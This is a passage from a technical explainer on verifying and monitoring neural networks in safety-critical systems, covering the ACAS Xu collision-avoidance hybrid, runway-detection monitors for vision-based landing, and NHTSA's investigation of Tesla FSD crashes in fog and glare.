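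The share of boxes that passed has to be calculated from the storage needed for those that failed, at 24 bytes per box. The original networks needed 974 kB, which implies that about 13% of boxes failed. Damour and colleagues trained two new sets of networks and report about 4 kB for each, or fewer than 0.1% of boxes. Christensen and colleagues cite 162 kB and 39 kB for the same two designs, which would mean that 2.2% and 0.5% of boxes failed. By either set of figures, the tools verified at least 97% of the boxes for the new networks. The boxes that needed the slower tools were mostly those in which the aircraft has to turn, so the share of boxes that passed is a poor guide to the share of dangerous encounters that the network handles.

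Estimates of the memory saved differ even more. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the networks in the two designs take up 122 and 218 MB, while Boniol and colleagues assume at least 65 MB for each of the five tables, or 325 MB in total. The original tables take up 4 GB, so these figures imply a reduction by a factor of between 12 and 33. It is unclear why the networks would be so large, since one of the designs has the same layer sizes as the original networks, which need only 2.4 MB.

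### What the switch costs

Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the hybrid with public code for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They checked every grid point instead of whole boxes and stored each point where the network was wrong.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
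| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The time is negligible for a system that decides once a second. Memory is a bigger concern, because 2.23% of the points account for over 99% of the storage in the vertical system. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB of the real tables, but their simplified systems are far smaller than the real ones. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take less memory than either hybrid, about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB.

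Checking points also proves less than checking boxes. A real encounter nearly always falls between grid points, so the system rounds it to the nearest one, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of the rounding.

Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input and store identical branches only once. The five diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, and give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point. The diagrams leave out the costs of the other advisories, which the system needs to avoid several intruders at once. For a single intruder, replacing the network with the diagrams looks like a better choice than restricting or retraining it.

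### Retraining until every box passes

Katz and colleagues planned to retrain after finding an error, and engineers could in principle keep finding errors and retraining until none remained. Retraining does help, and Damour and colleagues used new networks to cut the storage for failed boxes to a sixth of its original size or less, even on the higher figures.

But retraining may never remove the last errors. Christensen and colleagues varied the number of layers, their width and the type of node, trained each version five times and kept the best networks. On average, these still disagreed with the tables at 0.35% and 2.23% of points. Beyond 50 to 100 nodes per layer, larger networks were hardly any better. Part of the difficulty is that values in the tables change abruptly. Damour and colleagues found that some costs jump from 0 to 15,000 at short range, and a small network tends to smooth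 out such jumps.

Retraining can introduce regressions, so the engineers must also repeat the whole verification after each retraining. In the hybrid, a regression enlarges the store of exceptions but does not make the system less safe, as long as the engineers rebuild the store for the new network. They can therefore stop retraining when the store is small enough.

### Shrinking the aircraft's ODD instead

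The hybrid restricts the network's operating domain but not the aircraft's. Slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the hybrid design, define the ODD as fixed ranges of the inputs. The system still covers those ranges completely, but the network's domain excludes every box that failed verification. The shuttle in the rain worked the same way, except that its attendant may perform better or worse than the sign detector. In ACAS Xu, the fallback is the same set of tables that the network imitates, so switching to it reduces neither service nor safety.

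Removing the failed boxes from the aircraft's ODD would be close to impossible. An operator can cap the aircraft's own speed or keep it out of busy airspace, but can't control whether an intruder approaches from the left at 3,000 feet. The failed boxes also tend to cover the situations in which the aircraft most needs an advisory.

The design needs a fallback that covers the whole domain and that people already trust. Damour and colleagues could treat the tables as the requirement because the authorities had recognised them as part of a standard, but that does not make them perfect. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten statements from the Reluplex work against the tables, four were false for at least one table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also notes that there is no proof that the networks prevent every collision. Verifying the hybrid shows that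 the aircraft will do what the tables prescribe, including any mistakes in them.

Such a fallback is rare because engineers who have a correct answer for every input seldom need a neural network. ACAS Xu needed one only because storing those answers took too much memory.

### Could it work for cameras?

ACAS Xu receives a few numbers measured by other equipment, whereas a camera network has to interpret a picture. The large image classifier in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 pixel values. Splitting the range of each value into just two parts, dark and bright, would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, a number with more than 45,000 digits. There is also no table that gives the right answer for each box.

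One of the competition's benchmarks uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. To avoid treating every pixel as an input, researchers put a second network in front of it that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers could divide them into boxes and verify each one. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and real ones may contain a puddle or a shadow that it never produces. The switch would also be hard to build, because the aircraft would need to know its position and heading to choose the right box, and it relies on the camera to find those out.

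Certificates for individual pictures are more practical because they need neither boxes nor a table. At Renault, a component could pass a weld to the operator whenever its certificate was too small. But current certificates cover only small disturbances. In the competition's benchmark for transformers, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, far less than rain or glare would change it. A defective weld that the component confidently mistakes for a good one could also get a large certificate.

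Designers can still give the network a smaller domain than the system if another sensor can detect whether an input falls within it. SMIRK's radar measures distance, for example, so its developers could use the camera network only within 50 m, where it missed few pedestrians before they added the OOD check. The evidence for that limit would be test results instead of a proof. Beyond 50 m, they would need another way to recognise pedestrians, and SMIRK doesn't have one.

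## Vision-based landing: drawing the domain's boundary and monitoring it in flight

An aircraft carries satellite navigation and inertial sensors that measure its position and attitude. Engineers can therefore define much of a vision-based landing system's operating domain as ranges of these measurements, and check in flight that the aircraft stays within them.

A vision-based landing system estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway from images taken by a camera in the nose. In one common design, a neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry gives the aircraft's position from those corners. Airliners can already land automatically, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, explain that the equipment is expensive and reduces the number of landings per hour, so airports use it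 only in bad weather. The researchers expect cameras to be most useful if airliners one day fly with a single pilot, who may have too much to do during landing.

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset for the first stage, drawing the box. Its training images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen viewpoint. The software can calculate the labels from the positions of the camera and the runway. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from other airports and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Ducoffe and colleagues report 14,433 training images, while Dario and colleagues report 12,212. The difference is 2,221, so the larger figure may include the synthetic test images.

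Ducoffe and colleagues define the approach by six parameters. Three describe the aircraft's position (distance, sideways angle and vertical angle) and three describe its attitude (yaw, pitch and roll). The permitted positions form a cone that narrows towards the runway. At the cone's outer end, 5.6 km away, the aircraft may be up to 390 m to either side of the centreline and between about 210 and 370 m above the runway.

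### From the aircraft to the image

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, show how experts can pass an ODD down from the aircraft to the component. They first require the system to work anywhere in the cone, then narrow that requirement to suit what the component can do. An object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the pilots intend to use, so they allow only positions in the cone of a single runway. That runway must be fully visible and have the usual stripes at its start. These restrictions go back to the engineers responsible for the aircraft, who may have to change the design or the operating conditions.

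The next step is to translate the domain into properties of images. Weather becomes contrast and brightness, and the cone becomes the set of positions and shapes the runway can have in an image. Cappi and colleagues list what people look for in a runway. Its outline and main markings are essential, while tyre marks help but the detector must work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference, so Cappi and colleagues would change the training data or retrain if an explanation method showed that the detector uses it.

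They also limited the domain to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They called this limit obsolete when they later connected Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render both. The limit came from the image generator and not from any known weakness of the detector, but a reader of the finished ODD could not have guessed that. Before the limit is lifted, a detector trained on clear days still needs tests in rain and darkness, and probably retraining.

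In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) redrew the cone because the first version included unrealistic approaches. They also added multi-runway airports, which handle 80% of commercial traffic.

| Parameter | Original LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the start of the runway |
| Sideways angle | 4° either way | 3° either way |
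| Vertical angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | 10° either way | 24° either way, 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | 10° either way | 30° beyond 4.5 km, then 15°, then 10° in the last 2.5 km |

An aircraft banked at 20° and 5 km out is outside the first domain but inside the second, so expert limits are partly a matter of judgement. The new limits on yaw and roll also depend on distance. The original ranges apply to each variable separately, so they allow every combination of values, including some that no pilot would fly.

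A sharp boundary also requires precise measurements. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions with five image sources, and the runways' locations differed slightly between sources. An aircraft near the edge of the cone could therefore be classed as inside with one source and outside with another, so they defined a margin around the ODD that extends to twice the normal limits.

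One detector was trained to find only runways inside the operational design domain (ODD), and another was trained to find those in the margin as well. The first still found 57% of the 8,178 margin runways in the test images, and the second found 95%. Leaving conditions out of the training targets therefore doesn't stop a detector from responding to them.

Inside the ODD, the second detector, which was trained on the margin, had a slightly higher average precision than the first, at 0.698 against 0.688, when correct detections in the margin were not penalised. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for finding runways and placing the boxes well. When the score counted those margin detections as false alarms, the second detector was lower, at 0.627 against 0.697.

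### Computing the domain from data

The alternative to expert limits is the method of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, which computes the domain from recorded samples:

1. Give each sample a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. Its value at a point is the point's affinity to that sample. Samples with close neighbours get wide kernels and isolated samples get narrow ones.
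2. Combine the affinities into one number for each point.
3. Check the combined affinity at any samples that engineers know to be outside the domain. If one exceeds a set maximum, shrink the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeat until none does.
4. Choose a threshold from valid samples held back for this purpose, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future valid samples, such as 10%. Points at or above the threshold are inside.

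The last step uses conformal prediction, as Chen and Zeng did for welds. For a single parameter, the kernel of sample i and the combined affinity are

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

Suppose the records contain only two approaches, one on the centreline (0°) and one at a sideways angle of 2°. For a gap of 2°, the method's rule gives both kernels a width σ of about 1°. At 1°, halfway between the samples, each affinity is exp(−0.5) = 0.61. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85, so the two samples together support this point more strongly than either does alone.

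| Sideways angle | Affinity to the sample at 0° | Affinity to the sample at 2° | Combined | Combined after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 3° | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 4° | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the domain runs from about −1.2° to 3.2°. Suppose engineers learn that 3° is outside the domain, and allow an affinity of at most 0.1 there. The kernel at 2° contributes most, so the method shrinks it. If each step halves σ², three steps are enough, and the boundary moves from 3.2° to 2.4°. This also removes the angles between 2.4° and 3° from the domain, although nobody reported a problem with them.

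The paper's aviation tests concern simplified collision avoidance systems. Experts had already defined a domain for these systems, so the researchers could compare their result with it. They used 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones, and set the thresholds to exclude at most 10% of valid records. More than 99% of the test points that the computed domains accepted were in the expert domain. But the computed domains covered only 59% of the test points in the expert domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the records contained no states from the rest. How much this would matter in service depends on how often aircraft enter the missing parts.

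The method is better at leaving holes in the domain. In another test, the researchers excluded encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the samples, wrongly included 55% of test points from the excluded region. The kernels included 4.2%, or 0.55% after shrinking. A domain defined by a separate range for each parameter, like the original LARD cone, can't have holes either.

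Landing has six parameters, and more dimensions make the threshold harder to choose. In a five-dimensional test with 1,000 samples, a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points outside the true domain. Calibrated thresholds kept out at least about 94% of such points in every domain tested.

### Plenty of data does not mean safe

A computed domain describes where somebody collected data, which may not be where the component is safe. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* acknowledges this limitation. Dangerous conditions stay in the domain if they appear in the records, and the researchers recommend using the result alongside expert knowledge, as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

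LARD 2.0 was designed for another purpose, but it provides a good test of the objection. Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate detector on the images from each of the five sources. The aircraft positions were nearly the same across sources, so the kernel method would draw almost the same six-parameter domain for every detector. But the detector trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. The boundary can't reflect this difference because the image source is not one of the six parameters.

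Limits set by experts have the same weakness. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the detector failed on about 20% of the test images inside the original cone and 22% of those outside it, so the cone hardly separated the images the detector could handle from those it could not.

Engineers could add the detector's failures to the samples known to be outside the domain. This would work if the failures clustered, for instance at steep angles. If they were scattered among successes, the method would exclude a small region around each failure, including conditions in which the detector works, and the next retraining would move the failures elsewhere.

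The objection is weaker for conditions that a computed domain excludes. Engineers have no evidence that the component works in conditions without data, so excluding those conditions is cautious, even if some would have been safe. Inside the boundary, only tests of the component itself can show that it is reliable.

### Three kinds of monitor

Torens and Gupta (2025) report in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* that certification guidance requires monitoring the environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data. Dario and colleagues add a third task, checking the network itself for signs of error, and sort all runtime monitors into three kinds.

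| Monitor | What it examines | What it should detect | Version in the runway experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Operating conditions, often from other sensors | Use outside the intended conditions | Compares position and attitude with the original LARD cone |
| OOD monitor | The input, before the network processes it | Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data | Measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges |
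| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The network's internal values or its output | Signs that the network is making an error | Compares internal values with those from correct detections in training |

The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct. Nobody can list that set in advance, so a scope monitor relies on indirect signs that an input may be outside it. These include unusual internal values, low confidence, high estimated uncertainty, and inconsistency over time, such as a runway that disappears from one image and returns in the next.

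Many methods published as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify them as scope monitors because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual picture or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Engineers should therefore judge these methods by whether they reject the network's errors, not by whether they reject unusual pictures.

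If an aircraft's nose points 15° away from the runway in perfect light, the ODD monitor reacts at once, though the image may look ordinary. If the camera becomes noisy while the position and attitude stay within their limits, the OOD monitor is the most likely to detect the problem. If the network mistakes a road for a runway in a clear image taken from a permitted position, only the scope monitor can detect the error.

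### What the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways inside the cone. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box. The required overlap for a correct box is 70%, compared with 50% in SMIRK's tests. The detector failed on 20.2% of the images.

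The first three numeric columns in this table are percentages of all test images. The last is the failure rate among the images the monitors accept, calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Failure rate when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
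| Scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD and scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD and scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together reject 41% of the images, and the detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. The scope monitor alone rejects 11%, and the detector's error rate on the rest is nearly the same, at 18.1%.

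The ODD monitor rejected 23% of the failures and 20% of the good images, and the OOD monitor rejected 20% and 19%. Differences this small could be due to chance, so neither monitor was clearly better on these images than rejecting a fifth of them at random. The scope monitor rejected 20% of the failures but only 8% of the good images.

Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors do catch largely different failures. But three monitors with unrelated alarms would have caught about 51% of the failures, compared with 48% here, and the gains from random alarms would also nearly add up. The table alone is therefore weak evidence that each kind of monitor detects its own type of problem.

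An ODD monitor's purpose is to keep the component within the conditions for which engineers have evidence, so it would also be unfair to judge it only by the errors it prevents. Most of the rejected test images were probably only slightly outside the cone, so they don't show how the detector would behave far outside it.

### Fog, blur and noise

A second experiment gives better evidence that the monitors differ. Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. The table shows results for some of the fifteen cases, as percentages of all images.

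| Damage | Detector fails | OOD monitor: missed | OOD monitor: false alarms | Scope monitor: missed | Scope monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

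The OOD monitor missed no failures under medium defocus blur because it rejected every image. In heavy fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those. The ODD excludes fog, so these alarms are arguably correct, although they count as false in the experiment. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such damage because they expect it to be rare.

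Medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's failures. But the OOD monitor raised alarms on 19% of the images, the same as for undamaged images. The blur apparently left all four measured properties within their usual ranges. Such a monitor detects only changes that affect the properties it measures. A driver assistance system on public roads had a similar gap in glare and fog.

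The scope monitor caught few of the failures in heavy noise. It checks the internal values behind each box the detector draws, so if the detector finds no runway, there may be nothing to check. The researchers recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove badly damaged images and leaving the less obvious cases to the scope monitor. Even so, they conclude that these monitors interrupt service too often for use in safety-critical systems.

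### Choosing how strict to be

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. In an example with invented figures, the detector would fail on 20 of 1,000 approaches, and engineers are considering three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Good approaches interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 15 | 5 | 60 |
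| Strict | 19 | 1 | 300 |

Moving from loose to medium interrupts ten more good approaches for each additional failure caught, and moving from medium to strict interrupts 60 more. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure and of an interruption, which engineers can weigh with the same kind of calculation as for the welds at Renault. A better monitor separates good approaches from bad ones more clearly, so it achieves the same safety with fewer interruptions.

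If most of the 300 interrupted approaches took place in haze, the strict threshold has in effect removed haze from the domain, even though the written ODD still includes it. In the runway experiment, the OOD and scope monitors together imposed a similar hidden restriction, rejecting 24% of the undamaged images that were inside the cone and that the detector got right. An airline that planned its operations from the ODD alone would get far less service than it expected.

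A false alarm rate per image is also a poor measure of how often alarms would occur over a whole landing. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft takes about 77 seconds to fly through the original cone. If the system checks one image per second and the scope monitor raises a false alarm on 8% of them, independently each time, only about one approach in 600 would finish without a false alarm.

A real system would therefore wait for several alarms in a row, much as Pai's taxiing aid waits for several detections. This removes isolated false alarms but delays the response to a real failure. Waiting doesn't help when the cause persists, as with haze or an unfamiliar type of runway, which can trigger alarms throughout the approach.

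The harm an interruption does also depends on who takes over. Today, two pilots can land by eye or climb away and try again. A single pilot who is already overloaded would have to take the task back. EASA (2026) consulted until August on draft guidance that extends to operations in which the human is remote or absent. If no human is present, the fallback has to be another automatic function, which must take over after each false alarm.

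### When frequent alarms call for retraining

When a monitor raises frequent alarms, engineers can check whether the detector was right on the rejected images. If it usually was, they need to improve the monitor and may not have to change the detector. The OOD monitor in the runway experiment, for example, rejected 19% of the undamaged test images. If its limits cut off 1% of the training images at each end of each property, a figure the researchers give as an example, it should reject at most 8% of similar images. It probably rejected more because 22 runways are too few to represent the rest. Recalculating the limits with images from more runways would take less work than retraining the detector.

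Retraining is the better remedy if the detector actually fails on the rejected images, the condition is common, and the operator can't avoid it. Crosswind could be such a condition, because an aircraft has to point partly into the wind to fly straight towards the runway. At 70 metres per second, a crosswind above about 12 metres per second requires a yaw of more than 10°, so a monitor that enforced the original cone would reject the entire approach. An airport with frequent crosswinds would lose much of its service. Bougacha and colleagues allow a yaw of up to 24° and include such views in the training images, and the results for their margin suggest that a detector can learn unusual angles from examples.

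Restriction is usually enough if the failures are rare or have a cause that someone can fix. If the camera is noisy, for example, the pilots can land without it until someone repairs it. Frosted blur is more difficult because the monitors missed most of the failures, so a rule against using the detector in such conditions would have little effect. The developers would have to retrain the detector on blurred images or build a monitor that recognises this kind of blur.

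Retraining also affects the monitors. Engineers have to refit the scope monitor because it compares the network's internal values with those from earlier correct detections, and a retrained network produces different values. They also have to recalculate the OOD monitor's limits if the training images have changed. The ODD monitor can stay as it is unless the new detector is meant to work in a wider domain.

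## Driver assistance in glare and fog: a monitor that missed the boundary

In the runway experiment, a missed alarm did no harm because the researchers used stored images. Tesla relies on the same kind of monitor in cars on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes. Additional software checks whether the cameras can still see well enough. If they can't, it should warn the driver, who has to take over when FSD can't cope.

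FSD is a Level 2 driving automation system, which means the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating domain.

Tesla's cars used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla developed its visibility detector during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

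A driver can see fog without help, but can't always tell what the cameras see. Low sun might blind a camera while the driver, with a visor and sunglasses, can still see the road well. The driver then has no obvious reason to take over unless the detector gives a warning.

### What the regulator has found

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, with one death and one injury.

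In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with no warning or one that came too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an updated detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. That effect could range from a slightly earlier warning to preventing the crash. Tesla did not claim a possible effect on the other six.

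Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because they are all cases in which something went wrong. The published record doesn't show how often the detector warned a driver in time or how many hours FSD drives in fog or glare.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD active. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. For example, if nobody has labelled a recording as foggy, a search for crashes in fog may miss it. Missing labels could also make it harder to find examples for retraining.

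NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six more incidents that may be related. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is normally the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

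### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several require Tesla to state how long the detector takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long the alert takes to follow, and how much later FSD disengages. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, even if FSD handed back control just before the crash.

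NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but false alarms may be one. Suppose visibility becomes dangerous once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector raises a false alarm every ten hours. The driver would get 100 false alerts for each real one and might learn to ignore them all. A quieter alert is less annoying but easier to miss when the danger is real. NHTSA separately asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the detector missed more real cases as a result.

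NHTSA also wants all messages and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, though its title alone proves little. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that chief executive Elon Musk overruled them. NHTSA has not published these allegations as findings.

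Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA postponed eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the answers on "Radar Saves Us", the driver alerts and the individual crashes. The public may never see much of them, since nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated that mentions no recall or published answers.

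### How far a car travels before the driver takes over

A warning helps only if it leaves the driver enough road to act on it. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t₁ is the time from the start of the danger to the alert, t₂ is the time the driver takes to respond, and a is the deceleration under braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), the alert comes one second after the danger starts, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which the same car could stop within 100 m.

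| Driver's takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Highest speed for stopping in 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 75 m | 150 m | 82 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 180 m | 255 m | 50 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 330 m | 405 m | 31 km/h |

If fog hides a stationary car until it is 100 m away, even the fastest of these drivers to react would start braking only 25 m from the car and hit it at about 88 km/h. So the alert has to come earlier, while the fog is still thickening, or the car has to slow down as visibility falls. Slowing down is a milder restriction than switching FSD off, and it gives the driver more time if the detector is late.

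Glare can be more sudden than fog because a car may come over a hill straight into low sun. But the sun, unlike a cloud of dust, is predictable. Software can calculate its position relative to the car from the time, the place and the car's heading, so it could warn the driver before the top of the hill.

### Is the driver ready?

The response time in the formula depends heavily on what the driver is doing when the alert comes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, in which drivers become less vigilant because the car handles routine driving smoothly. A system that works well on most days can therefore make drivers slower to respond when they have to take over.

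Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to stay attentive at all times, but some of its public statements suggest otherwise. NHTSA listed 15 examples for Tesla to explain. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. In another, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already written to Tesla in 2025 with concerns that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

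UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that in November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, which monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving modes. If drivers in those modes look away more often, they will need longer to take control while the car is also moving faster.

A crash in California in October 2026 may be an extreme case. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD active. Digital Trends cautions that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and they have not linked the crash to poor visibility.

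### A better detector, retraining, radar or a ban

A better detector would be the easiest remedy to deliver. Carrier Management (2026) notes that Tesla typically resolves safety issues with over-the-air software updates. Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine suggests that the first update was not enough. A lower alarm threshold would make the detector react sooner but, as with the runway monitors, would also cause more false alarms.

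Retraining the driving network on images of fog and glare could help when the images still contain enough information. Light fog reduces contrast, and a network can learn to cope with that. If the sun has turned part of an image pure white, training cannot recover a car that was there. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare. If this means the network uses raw sensor readings, it might preserve some detail that ordinary image processing discards. NHTSA asked for the test results and a list of the cars that can use it.

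Version 15 is a broader example of retraining. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* describes better adaptation to bad weather and a new image-processing network trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla claims that critical interventions by drivers fell by a factor of 25, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla gave no baseline. The figure also isn't specific to poor visibility, so it is little help in judging whether the new version would have avoided the nine crashes.

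Radar would address the problem more directly. It measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, which sunlight doesn't affect and which pass through fog and dust far better than light does. It could have helped in the crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, although nobody has shown that it would have prevented them. Unlike new software, radar would have to be installed in each car at a workshop.

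Musk's main argument against radar is that sensors can contradict each other, and this ambiguity is riskier than relying on cameras alone. The argument has some merit. Suppose that in fog the cameras miss 10% of vehicles ahead and radar independently misses 5%. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something would miss only 0.5%. But if the cameras cause one needless braking per 1,000 hours and the radar causes three, the car would brake needlessly about four times in that period. In clear weather, when the cameras miss very little, the radar might do more harm than good.

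Engineers could let the radar brake on its own only when visibility is poor. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise poor visibility, which is the function NHTSA is investigating.

Musk also argues that people drive with their eyes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. But people crash in fog too, so his argument better supports the claim that cameras can match a human driver than the claim that they are safe enough in fog. Tesla could fairly reply that the published crashes don't show that FSD with an attentive driver is more dangerous in fog than the driver alone. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a fair comparison would also need mileage in each kind of weather.

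A ban on using FSD in fog or glare would depend on a detector, like the shuttle's ban on heavy rain. Weather reports would help with widespread fog but might miss a single fog bank. A ban that exists only in the manual would leave drivers to guess what the cameras can see. It would also conflict with Tesla's marketing, since Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

For cars already on the road, the most practical remedy is probably to alert the driver earlier and slow the car automatically, because both need only software. New cars could also use radar to cover cases where the cameras have lost the information altogether.

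### Mercedes Drive Pilot and the price of a narrow domain

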